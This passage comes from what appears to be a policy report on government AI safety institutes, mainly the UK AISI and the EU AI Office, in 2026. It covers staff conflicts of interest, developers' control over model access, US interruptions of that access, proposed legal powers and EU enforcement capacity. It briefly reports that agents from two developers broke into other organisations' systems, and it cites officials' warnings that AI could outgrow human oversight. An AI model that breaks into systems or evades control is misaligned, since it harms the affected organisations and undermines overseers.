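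Researchers who come from labs may have the same problem, because labs often pay partly in shares, and some researchers cannot sell theirs quickly if the company is private. The usual alternative is recusal, which means taking no part in work that concerns the company. A tester recused from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has very little left to test, whereas a bank supervisor recused from one bank can still supervise hundreds of others. A rule against judging any former employer would have excluded Irving from work on both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

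Friendships are even harder to regulate. People who work on AI safety have often studied together, written papers together or worked at the same labs. An institute can ask staff to declare close relationships and avoid putting anyone in charge of testing a friend's model, but it cannot recruit experts who know nobody at the labs. Its staff's contacts there are also partly why developers take its findings seriously.

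Among senior staff, even the appearance of a conflict of interest can reduce trust in an institution. Paul Christiano, who had worked at US CAISI under two administrations, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee in September 2026. His knowledge could make OpenAI safer, but a rival developer might reasonably wonder what he had learned about its models at CAISI.

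The best-documented British case concerns Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI. He chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research, including on AI, but never worked for UK AISI. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced him as managing director of international affairs, a job that involves dealing with governments outside North America. Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that he planned to keep both positions.

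Officials had known since 31 July, according to a letter to Parliament by the science minister, McDonald (2026). They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Two days later, Clifford decided to resign.

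McDonald let him stay until 6 November under tighter conditions, which included fortnightly reports to the department and a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. The minister also ordered a review of how the department handles such conflicts, but did not say when recusal would be insufficient. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* pointed out that Anthropic had also recruited Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the institute. The safeguards may well have worked as officials intended, but MPs and journalists did not trust them.

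### Cooling-off periods when experts are scarce

The government's Business Appointment Rules apply to civil servants for up to two years after they leave for outside jobs. Departments decide most cases and can impose a waiting period, ban lobbying or bar the person from particular work. The Civil Service Commission has advised on the most senior civil servants since October 2025, when the government abolished a separate advisory committee. Junior staff need permission only in certain circumstances, for example if they have had official dealings with the new employer or know its competitors' commercial secrets. Many model testers would meet at least one of these criteria. Departments generally publish decisions only for senior staff, so outsiders cannot see what conditions applied to the moves to OpenAI.

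A cooling-off period, during which a former official may not work for firms in the field, makes it less likely that a firm will reward leniency with an immediate job. It also gives the official's confidential information time to go out of date. This matters to developers too, because an institute's testers may see several rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic and Google would have good reason to share less with an institute whose testers regularly moved straight to OpenAI.

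But a long ban would make hiring harder. A researcher who accepts a two-year appointment and then has to wait a year before joining a lab would be away for three years, in a field where missing even one is a serious setback. Many would refuse the appointment. Others might avoid promotion to stay outside the rules, as the American regulators did with their salaries. And if the expertise theory is right, a ban gives testers less reason to become good at their work.

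The government could pay people while they wait. Suppose 50 technical staff left each year and all spent six months on full pay. At £104,000 to £128,000 a year each, including pensions, this would cost £2.6 million to £3.2 million, or up to 5% of the institute's budget. The loss of 25 person-years of skilled work would matter more than the money, unless the leavers could teach or do unrelated research in the meantime.

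A better rule would probably depend on the job. Leaders who negotiate with developers or advise ministers could face a long ban on lobbying, since a company might hire them for their contacts. For engineers, a few months of paid leave before joining a developer and a ban on using its rivals' secrets would deal with most of the risk. The institute could also publish how many former staff join each developer, without naming the individuals, so that Parliament could see whether one company was hiring an unusual number.

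### Conflicts that belong to the whole institute

Rules for individuals cannot remove UK AISI's dependence on the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute can no longer count on the goodwill of the labs that give it early access. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

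There is no public evidence that UK AISI has softened a finding to stay on good terms with a developer. But even staff with no shares in the labs, no friends there and no wish to work there would know that the institute might lose access to a developer's next model if it published a harsh report. A levy would not change this, because it would provide money but not access to models.

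## Getting access to models and negotiating with developers

Access to a frontier model can mean anything from an ordinary chatbot account to a full copy of the model. In Britain the developer chooses which kind the government gets, and that choice limits what even the best testers can conclude.

| What testers receive | What they can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product treats an ordinary user | What the model could do without its safeguards |
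| An early version | Whether a dangerous ability is coming, while there is time to act | Whether the released version will behave the same way |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | How hard it is to get past them |
| Internal records and interviews | Whether the developer's claims about training, incidents and security hold up | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tried |
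| The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Nearly anything that testing can reveal, in private and at any length | How the developer trained the model |

When a tester asks the public version of a model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the model may not know the answer, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. The tester can find out which by asking a version without safeguards, but then has to return to the protected version to see how much effort it takes to get the answer out. An institute needs access to both versions to tell ministers how worried they should be.

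Developers have good reason not to share the weights of closed models, because anyone who stole them would have the whole model. A government that held the weights would need a lot of computing power and security as good as the developer's. Most governments would probably do better to ask for plenty of time with a version that has no safeguards and runs on the developer's machines. But the developer may then be able to see the tests, which is a problem if they draw on state secrets.

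How long evaluators have access to a model also matters. At a July 2026 hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard complained that UK AISI had been unable to verify how effective the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was. He added that the institute's results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only interim because it had so little time for testing. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the institute had carried out a "pretty full set of evaluations". They could both be right, since a team can run all its tests without having time to run each one properly.

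A government also needs more specialists when a developer gives it less time to test a model. On the assumptions in the earlier staffing calculation, testing one release in four risk areas takes 32 person-weeks. Sixteen people can do that in two weeks, but if the developer offers only one week, the government needs 32.

Testers also need permission to publish. In an exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An institute in the same position could still warn ministers privately, but nobody outside government could check its reasoning.

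### Britain's voluntary agreements

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. But in 2024 Computer Weekly wrote that MPs were concerned about a Politico report that the institute had been unable to get some of the models it expected.

The government has since signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, and UK AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The memorandums are not legally binding, so a company could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

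Narayan said that by July 2026 the institute had evaluated all the core recent models from these three companies before release. He did not mention Meta or xAI, which also build large models in the United States.

These arrangements give the British government early warning. Narayan said that UK AISI passes what it learns to the national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can then protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services before attackers get the model.

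Developers get free expert testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. A developer would much rather learn of a weakness privately from British officials than from a hacker. Developers can also cite the institute's tests in their safety documents, which may reassure customers, although the institute refuses to declare any model safe. Cooperation may also make a law less likely, because ministers can point out that the voluntary system works.

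Evaluations take up a developer's staff time, carry a small risk of leaks and may produce an embarrassing finding. These drawbacks are minor enough that a safety-minded company will usually want to take part. But the company can also withdraw with little loss if its priorities change or a more powerful government objects.

### The access disputes of 2026

In April 2026 the UK was the only country outside the United States whose government testers received Claude Mythos Preview. On 28 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work, and that Britain would cooperate with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Those countries could study Britain's methods and results but did not have the model itself.

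In June a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Because the directive applied by nationality, it could cover even foreign engineers in California, so an agreement between Anthropic and the British government offered little protection against it. The two models were probably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Maynard said the institute had tested in a hurry. At the same hearing on 8 July, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the US had delayed British access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. If these were all the same episode, the directive delayed UK AISI's access but did not block it completely.

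The White House then took a larger part in deciding who could use the most powerful models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relays a CNBC report of 17 July that the partner lists for both now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. The lists mostly concerned organisations that wanted to use the models rather than test them. Even so, foreign governments now had to consider Washington's wishes as well as the companies'.

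On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) explains that the stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is sensible if a model can find weaknesses in widely used software. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so delay left Britain with less time to fix it.

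Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. When it announced the model, it said that only a set of US organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it would have given UK AISI the model if the decision had been its alone. An unnamed American official told Politico that reviewing new models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests that Anthropic was following the government's wishes before the press reported them.

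The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries the story and calls the reversal a softer stance on international AI safety. The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October. It was longer for at least one model, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before 24 September. The reversal allowed developers to share models with Britain again but did not require them to.

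Other governments had even less access. Narayan told MPs in July that no other country outside the US had pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the EU AI Office had none, despite the size of the European market. Narayan had an interest in making Britain look exceptional, but no other government has publicly contradicted him. Mythos 5.1 initially went only to American organisations, so in September neither the EU nor Britain had access to it, although Britain had been given pre-release access to earlier models.

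### Whether access limits governments more than talent

These events are a fair test of the claim that access limits governments more than talent does, and they show that good staff were not enough to secure access. In April, UK AISI received the most worrying model yet built. In September, it could not get that model's successor, although its technical team was about the same. Its leadership had changed, but the reason the American official gave, "because they're American companies", has nothing to do with who was running the institute.

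Technical staff may have been necessary for getting access to models. The institute's technical team roughly tripled between May 2024, when MPs were worried that it could not get some models, and the summer of 2026, when it was testing every important model from three companies. Developers had little reason to give an unreleased model to officials who could do nothing useful with it, since every extra person with access is a security risk. Other things also changed over those two years, including how dangerous the models were, so the team's growth explains only part of the improvement in access.

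Comparing countries also supports the view that talent matters. Canada belongs to the same intelligence alliance as Britain and the United States and has its own AI safety institute, but it did not receive Mythos Preview in April. Friendship with Washington was therefore not enough to secure access either. Britain had a much larger testing team than Canada, with a three-year record. But it also had DeepMind's headquarters and had organised the first summit, so the comparison can't show how much the team contributed.

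Losing access can do more harm than the time lost suggests, because an institute can plan around vacancies but can't choose when it loses access. The interruption in September came just as a new model appeared, which is when early testing is most valuable. Turnover may still take up more time. On the assumptions in the previous section, an institute whose staff stay for two years on average might lose 22% of its working time to turnover, while seventeen days without access is under 5% of a year.

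Which of these limits a government meets first probably matters more than which is tighter in general. A government with no testers will struggle to persuade a developer to share anything. Once it has a good team, as Britain does, extra recruits do little to protect it from a decision in Washington. Germany could expect a real improvement from spending its next €50 million on testers, while Britain might gain more by spending the same amount on computing or diplomacy.

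### What a government can bargain with

Britain cannot threaten American developers with much, because its market is smaller than the EU's and it has less influence over them than the US government does. It has relied on being useful to the developers, but governments can also bargain in other ways.

| Source of bargaining power | Who is well placed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | The EU | Keeping a model out also hurts the government's own citizens and businesses |
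| Legal powers | The EU | A company may leave, or may have contrary orders from Washington |
| Useful test results | The UK | Developers can get similar results elsewhere |
| Classified knowledge | The UK and other countries with strong intelligence agencies | US agencies may have the same knowledge |
| Computing, electricity and sites | Countries with cheap power and fast planning decisions | Developers can choose between many countries |
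| Alliance with Washington | The UK, Canada, Japan and Australia | Washington can change its mind |

Only test results and classified knowledge depend heavily on specialists, and both are losing value. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. A developer that can have a model tested in San Francisco by people it already knows may still find a second opinion from London useful, but no longer needs one. The institute can stay ahead only by finding things that others miss.

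Computing may offer more room to bargain. At the July hearing Narayan described a "ladder of strategic leverage", in which Britain would first get enough of the inputs it cannot make, then buy them from several suppliers, and finally build some technology so well that other countries need it. He said he had personally negotiated for 100,000 advanced chips to come to Britain and had met the chip companies Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova to reduce dependence on a single supplier.

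The early steps of this ladder mostly make Britain a better customer. Buying many Nvidia chips gives the government the computing power to run tests, but it gives Anthropic no reason to share a model. The third step could give it one, because the government would have something to withhold if American developers relied on a British inference chip or British safety software. But that is years away, and UK AISI has so far given its best-known software, Inspect, to everyone for free.

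Data centres could give governments leverage sooner. Narayan said that Britain's AI growth zones, where the government speeds up planning and permits, had supported more than £28 billion of private investment. A company can threaten to go to another country before it builds, but once it owns buildings and equipment that it cannot move, it has more reason to stay on good terms with the government. Ministers could ask for testing commitments in return for quick approval of a site, at least from companies that develop models as well as run data centres. But ministers also want the investment, and a rival country might not ask for any commitments.

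The alliance with Washington was decisive in 2026 and is the hardest source of power to control. Donald Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, met at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico reported the request to withhold models. Good relations between the leaders did not prevent the request. Neither government has explained what changed by 11 October, so the change should not be credited to UK AISI's reputation, a private promise or any other single cause.

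### What specialists contribute to negotiations

Technical staff are most useful before a negotiation starts, when somebody has to decide what to ask for. An official might be satisfied with "early access to GPT-5.5", but a tester would also ask for a version without safeguards, the final configuration of the safeguards, enough tokens to let the model finish long tasks, and two weeks rather than two days. In Maynard's examples, some of these were missing, and UK AISI couldn't answer all of its questions about the models despite having early access.

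Specialists can also tell whether a developer's offer is worth accepting. A developer may refuse to share records of its training runs but offer a briefing from its safety team. A lawyer can see that this is less than the government asked for, but the government needs an engineer to judge whether the briefing would still give officials the information they need, and what to ask if it doesn't.

Finally, they can offer developers something in return for access. In its work on safeguards, UK AISI received non-public tools and information from Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave the companies reports of weaknesses that they could fix. Each successful exchange makes the next request easier and builds a relationship that a minister can't build in an annual meeting with a chief executive.

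Parliament has used the institute's specialists in a similar way. On 13 October 2026, MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they worked with UK AISI. The institute appeared last, with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). That order let MPs ask people who had tested the companies' models about the companies' answers. It would have been more useful if the institute had not depended on the same companies for access to their next models.

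Specialists can do only so much, because the most important talks in September and October were between governments, about national security and control of American technology. An expert in elicitation could explain why two weeks of testing would help both countries, but could not make it matter to the White House.

### The November letter and the Manchester Compact

UK AISI's influence on diplomacy was clearest at the end of November 2026. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, about what their own research showed and what governments should do. The next day he received a four-page letter from de Zoete and Burnikell, the institute's directors. On Monday he quoted the letter to a committee of senior MPs, and his office published it that afternoon.

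According to the passages he read out, companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. De Zoete and Burnikell were highly uncertain how far the speedup would go, including whether AI could eventually improve itself without humans. They thought AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee and control them if development continued on its current course.

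These were careful claims, and Burnham made them the basis for a strong political position. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He proposed four principles:

1. People should be able to control AI, tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
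3. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI should serve the public good, and developers should keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to these as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

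Without technical staff, the prime minister could still have made the same speech after talking to Amodei and Hassabis, but he would have been relying on two people whose companies are building the technology and may benefit from how governments respond. The letter gave him advice from people who work for him, though it did not make him wholly independent of the companies. Testers can measure what a finished model can do, but how much a company uses AI to build its next model is visible mainly from inside the company, so de Zoete and Burnikell probably had to rely partly on what developers told them about this.

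The third principle could change this. Burnham told the committee that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which would give them much deeper access than UK AISI has now. They could see failed safeguards, internal incidents and models that the company never plans to release. His office's announcement mentions only independent checks, so it isn't clear how committed the government is to embedding experts. Embedding would also take many more specialists. Placing two people in each of six companies would take only 12 at a time, but they would need to be replaced often so that they don't become too close to their hosts.

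Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both the US and China. The events of September show that if Washington stays out of the compact, an American developer could agree to independent checks and then have to turn British checkers away. China's support matters because its companies release powerful open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

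UK AISI can help to some extent. Its staff can draft a standard that engineers in Washington and Beijing would recognise as workable, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an honest broker because neither superpower created it. The institute currently looks very dependent on the White House, and it may find that role easier to play in China if it looks less so.

### Whether the institute should have legal powers

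Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that the dangers behind this promise were hypothetical at the time, but that models have since gained the dangerous abilities in question.

The government has moved slowly on giving UK AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would do so, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). A medical regulator can check an AI tool that reads X-rays, but it has no obvious way to test a general model that may help someone attack a hospital's computers. A year later Narayan said he was not ruling out a statutory footing. In September 2026 the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked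 him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised UK AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee rightly treated the lack of power to demand a model and the lack of power to stop its release as separate gaps, because a government could insist on testing every model and still let the developer decide whether to release it.

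Legal powers would also protect the institute's independence, because a developer could no longer answer a harsh report by withholding its next model. A law could set a minimum testing period and require access to the model's final configuration, which would deal with Maynard's complaints. And it would apply to companies that don't volunteer, whereas the present system puts the most scrutiny on those that already cooperate.

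Narayan's main argument against changing the system is that it works. He told MPs in July that Britain had obtained its access through "capability, not statute", and that to his knowledge no country outside the US had obtained early access by law. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because hardly any country had tried and the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until the following month. It also became less convincing after September.

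The stronger argument against such a law is that Britain may not be able to enforce it. The companies build their models mostly abroad and could release them in Britain late or not at all, the risk that worried Jonathan Reynolds when he rejected mandatory testing. Narayan also noted that Britain has no legal authority over Chinese open-weight models. A law that covered only companies with interests in Britain would miss some of the most dangerous releases.

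Legal powers could make UK AISI's tests worse even if the companies complied. At present, engineers at a lab can share an unfinished tool with a tester because both want to find the problem. If the tester could use the findings to block a release, the lab's lawyers would want to read everything first. UK AISI might then get the models it was legally entitled to but lose the informal help that makes its tests good. The government could instead give the powers to a separate regulator, with the institute as its technical adviser, though developers might not believe that the two bodies would keep confidential information from each other.

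A British law requiring developers to submit models would have made more difference to the American request in September than to the American directive in June. Because the request was not an order, the law would have given Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to refuse it, or at least to ask Washington for an exception. The directive was binding, so a company subject to both laws would have had to break one of them, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the American one.

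The best case is therefore for a limited power that Britain could use. Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to give the institute the final version, with and without safeguards, for a fixed period before British customers receive it. The government could waive the delay when a foreign government had lawfully blocked access, so that companies did not face impossible demands. This would not guarantee testing before an American release, and British users would sometimes get models late. But a developer could no longer sell a model in Britain while choosing to withhold it from British testers.

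Ministers have so far been more willing to provide money than powers. The autumn Budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may lead to some powers over AI companies, depending on how broadly ministers can use it. If ministers gain the power to demand models, they will need people to decide whether a company has complied and defend that decision in court. Most of them would be new staff, because UK AISI has built its team around testing and research.

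## Enforcing the EU AI Act with few specialists

The European Union already has the kind of legal powers over AI developers that British ministers are still debating. Its rules for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, began enforcing them on 2 August 2026. The unit that supervises the most capable models had 38 people at the time.

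### What each power requires

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) goes through the Office's powers article by article. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information, such as a summary of the training data or the developer's own reports on a model. A lawyer can draft the demand, but a specialist has to decide what to ask and whether the reply answers it. For example, a developer might truthfully report that its model failed 90% of a set of hacking tasks. A lawyer working alone might accept that figure, but an evaluator would want to know how many tokens the model had for each attempt and whether its score was still rising when they ran out.

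The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). An interview requires someone in the room who understands the engineer well enough to ask follow-up questions, whereas an official who doesn't understand a document can show it to a colleague later.

Article 92 lets the Office test a model itself when the documents are not enough, or when its panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a serious risk. The Office can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. This power needs the most specialists, because it involves all the work described earlier, from defining a threat to interpreting the score. The standard of proof is also higher than for a research institute. UK AISI can publish a result with a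 list of its weaknesses, but the Office may have to defend its result in court against the developer's engineers.

Under Article 93 the Office can order a company to comply with the rules or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. If a developer offered a new filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, the Office would need a red team to attack the filter before accepting the offer.

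The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's owner. Calculating a fine is mostly work for lawyers and economists, but somebody must first find a breach, and the evidence for it will often be technical.

### How many people supervise the models

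*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports the most useful staffing figures, which a Commission official gave at the end of July 2026.

| Part of the AI Office | Staff |
|---|---|
| AI safety unit | 38 |
| Regulation and compliance unit | 34 |
| Four other units, advisers and management | 73 |
| Total | 145 |

About half the Office has little to do with enforcement. Besides the compliance and safety units, the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four units, for robotics, innovation policy, health and "societal good", and much of their work is to encourage Europeans to use AI. The compliance unit enforces the Act but also deals with banned uses of AI and many other systems. Only the safety unit works mainly on the risks of the most advanced models, and not everyone in it runs tests.

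Other counts of the safety unit are close to 38. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. Earlier in 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The New York Times counted about 40 in September. The unit does not seem to have grown much in the year it gained its powers.

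The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the AI Act, proposes another 38 posts, which the Commission will get only if the EU's 2027 budget provides the money. The Commission estimated that the amendments would create work for 53 people, and planned to move 15 existing staff and add 38 new ones. There has been some confusion about the new posts, which the Associated Press described in July as 38 people joining the Office to monitor AI companies.

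Most of that work is not testing frontier models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the amended Act makes the Office responsible for many finished AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. The Office must also set up a "sandbox" where companies can test new systems under supervision. It will have these new duties even if it doesn't get the budget. If it does, the 15 people who move will still leave other work behind, and the Commission's own proposal described its staff as already fully occupied with the Act.

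### Why the Office finds it hard to hire

The Office's job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are better than they look. A UK AISI engineer on the top salary of £145,000 keeps about £89,000 after income tax and National Insurance, or roughly $120,000. Low tax therefore narrows the gap with London, at least for the Office's best-paid recruits, but it makes little difference to someone with a $500,000 offer from a lab.

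The Office also can do little to improve a job offer. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the pay scales are rigid, whereas UK AISI can add a technical allowance. Selection takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

All staff must be EU citizens, so the Office could not have hired Xander Davies, the American who leads UK AISI's red team, or a British researcher without an EU passport. The Office also faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though Baneth doubted that any formal rule required it. Siddhi Pal of interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small. That is hard to reconcile with interface's own data, which put more than 17,000 people in the top tier in Germany alone.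 The claim is more plausible for the few people who have tested or built frontier models, many of whom already live in London or California and would have to move to Brussels.

The Office has still made some good appointments. Its safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google, Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, and Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. But at least two people left the Office for UK AISI in 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job by the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began.

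### The July 2026 call for staff

In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 jobs in the safety and compliance units. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) lists openings for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but not the number of each. These jobs probably overlap with the 38 proposed posts, though the advert does not link the two.

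The technology specialists would design and run evaluations, investigate possible breaches and deal with companies. The advert lists ten kinds of expertise, including machine learning, security, auditing and AI hardware. If half of the 40 jobs went to technology specialists, the Office would get two people for each kind.

Suppose a Dutch red-teamer at a London start-up saw the advert. The process would go like this:

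1. She fills in a form by noon on 8 September 2026 and registers in a separate database for contract staff. The Commission considers only people who have done both.
2. The Commission stores her form and searches the database whenever a post becomes vacant. The jobs are for 2027, so she could easily wait four months before anything happens.
3. If she is among the best matches, she may have to take a computer-based multiple-choice test, unless she has already passed it. All the contract staff must pass this test, called CAST, including people with years of published research.
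4. She has an interview. An invitation to the test or the interview does not commit the Commission to offering her anything.
5. If she gets the job, she moves to Brussels on a one-year contract. The Commission can extend it, but only up to six years in total.

She also has to know one EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to work in it. This might exclude an Irish engineer who speaks only English, though not someone who speaks Dutch and English. The Commission can also postpone or cancel the whole recruitment if the budget changes.

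UK AISI also hires on fixed terms, but it could offer the Dutch red-teamer two years in the city where she already lives. A job in Brussels would guarantee her only one year, after a long wait and a move abroad, so she might reasonably prefer UK AISI.

A common test protects applicants and the public by making it harder for managers to hire their friends, and citizenship rules may reassure governments that share sensitive information. But the test is a poor way to find someone who can break a model's safeguards. The Commission could keep its citizenship rule and still let specialists take a practical exercise, like UK AISI's skills assessments, instead of the test.

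### Pour Demain's estimate of 160 staff

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports the recommendation and Pour Demain's view that the Office's planned staff and budget are inadequate, but does not explain how the figure was calculated. Eight think tanks later asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

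The estimate of 160 staff looks plausible. The most demanding case in the earlier staffing calculation needed 48 full-time testers, and the Office would also need people to build tests, run secure computers, read submissions from dozens of companies and prepare legal cases. UK AISI has about 200 staff and does no enforcement. A regulator that did little testing of its own, however, could manage with far fewer than 160.

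How fast the Office must grow depends on which staff count toward the target of 160 by the end of 2030. If only the safety unit counts, the Office starts from 38 and must add about 28 people a year, net of departures. If the whole compliance unit counts too, it starts from 72 and must add 20 a year. Some of the compliance unit's work is on general-purpose models, so the fairest figure is between the two.

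The Office has grown this fast before. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, with around 30 working on implementing the Act, according to a complaint by the German MEP Axel Voss reported by European Business Review. If those 30 are comparable with the staff of today's two enforcement units, their number has grown by about 26 a year. Voss wanted at least 200 people in the two units, so meeting Pour Demain's target might not satisfy him.

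Keeping 160 people may be harder than finding them. If all of them had contracts limited to six years, the Office would have to replace about 27 a year to stay the same size, and more if people left early.

Money should not be the main obstacle. The Commission's budget for the amendments allows €4.858 million a year for 48 contract staff and national experts on loan, or about €101,000 each. At that rate, 160 people would cost around €16 million a year, less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget, and even twice that would be a small expense for a bloc of 27 countries. The EU could probably afford to pay testers much more if its staff rules allowed it.

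### What could stand in for staff

The Office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time shortly before enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the Office can appoint its members to carry out evaluations. The members have other jobs, so comparing their number with the safety unit's headcount overstates the panel's capacity. If each gave two days a month, the panel would provide 1,440 days a year, about as much as seven full-time staff. Its members are probably most useful for choosing which risks to study and criticising the Office's methods. The panel could also supply specialists the Office needs only occasionally, such as virologists.

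Contractors can do longer pieces of work. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and part of the contract covers testing the safety and security of AI agents. Contractors can set their own salaries and hire Americans, so they avoid several of the Office's recruitment problems. But Christoph thinks qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The Office also needs its own experts to specify the tests and notice if a contractor has elicited a model's capabilities poorly.

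The Commission also has its own scientists at the Joint Research Centre, whose European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency studies the algorithms of large online platforms. The Commission's description of the AI Office places the centre on the AI Board, which coordinates national authorities, but mentions no particular role for it in testing frontier models. The centre's engineers and computers could help the Office, but studying how a platform recommends videos is rather different from testing whether a model can take over a corporate network. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may be more immediately useful, because it supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

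The code of practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their obligations, saves the Office the most work. A developer that follows it assesses its own model's risks, decides how to reduce them and reports to the Office. Officials then check the developer's reasoning, which takes much less time than repeating the tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. The Commission says it will trust signatories more and send more questions to everyone else, which lets a small team concentrate on fewer companies.

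This arrangement relies on developers that have a commercial interest in the result. Some delegation is unavoidable, since no regulator could repeat every internal test, but it has failed badly in aviation regulation. The summer's incidents also raise doubts about whether signing the code is a good reason to trust a company, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose agents broke into other organisations' systems, had both signed it.

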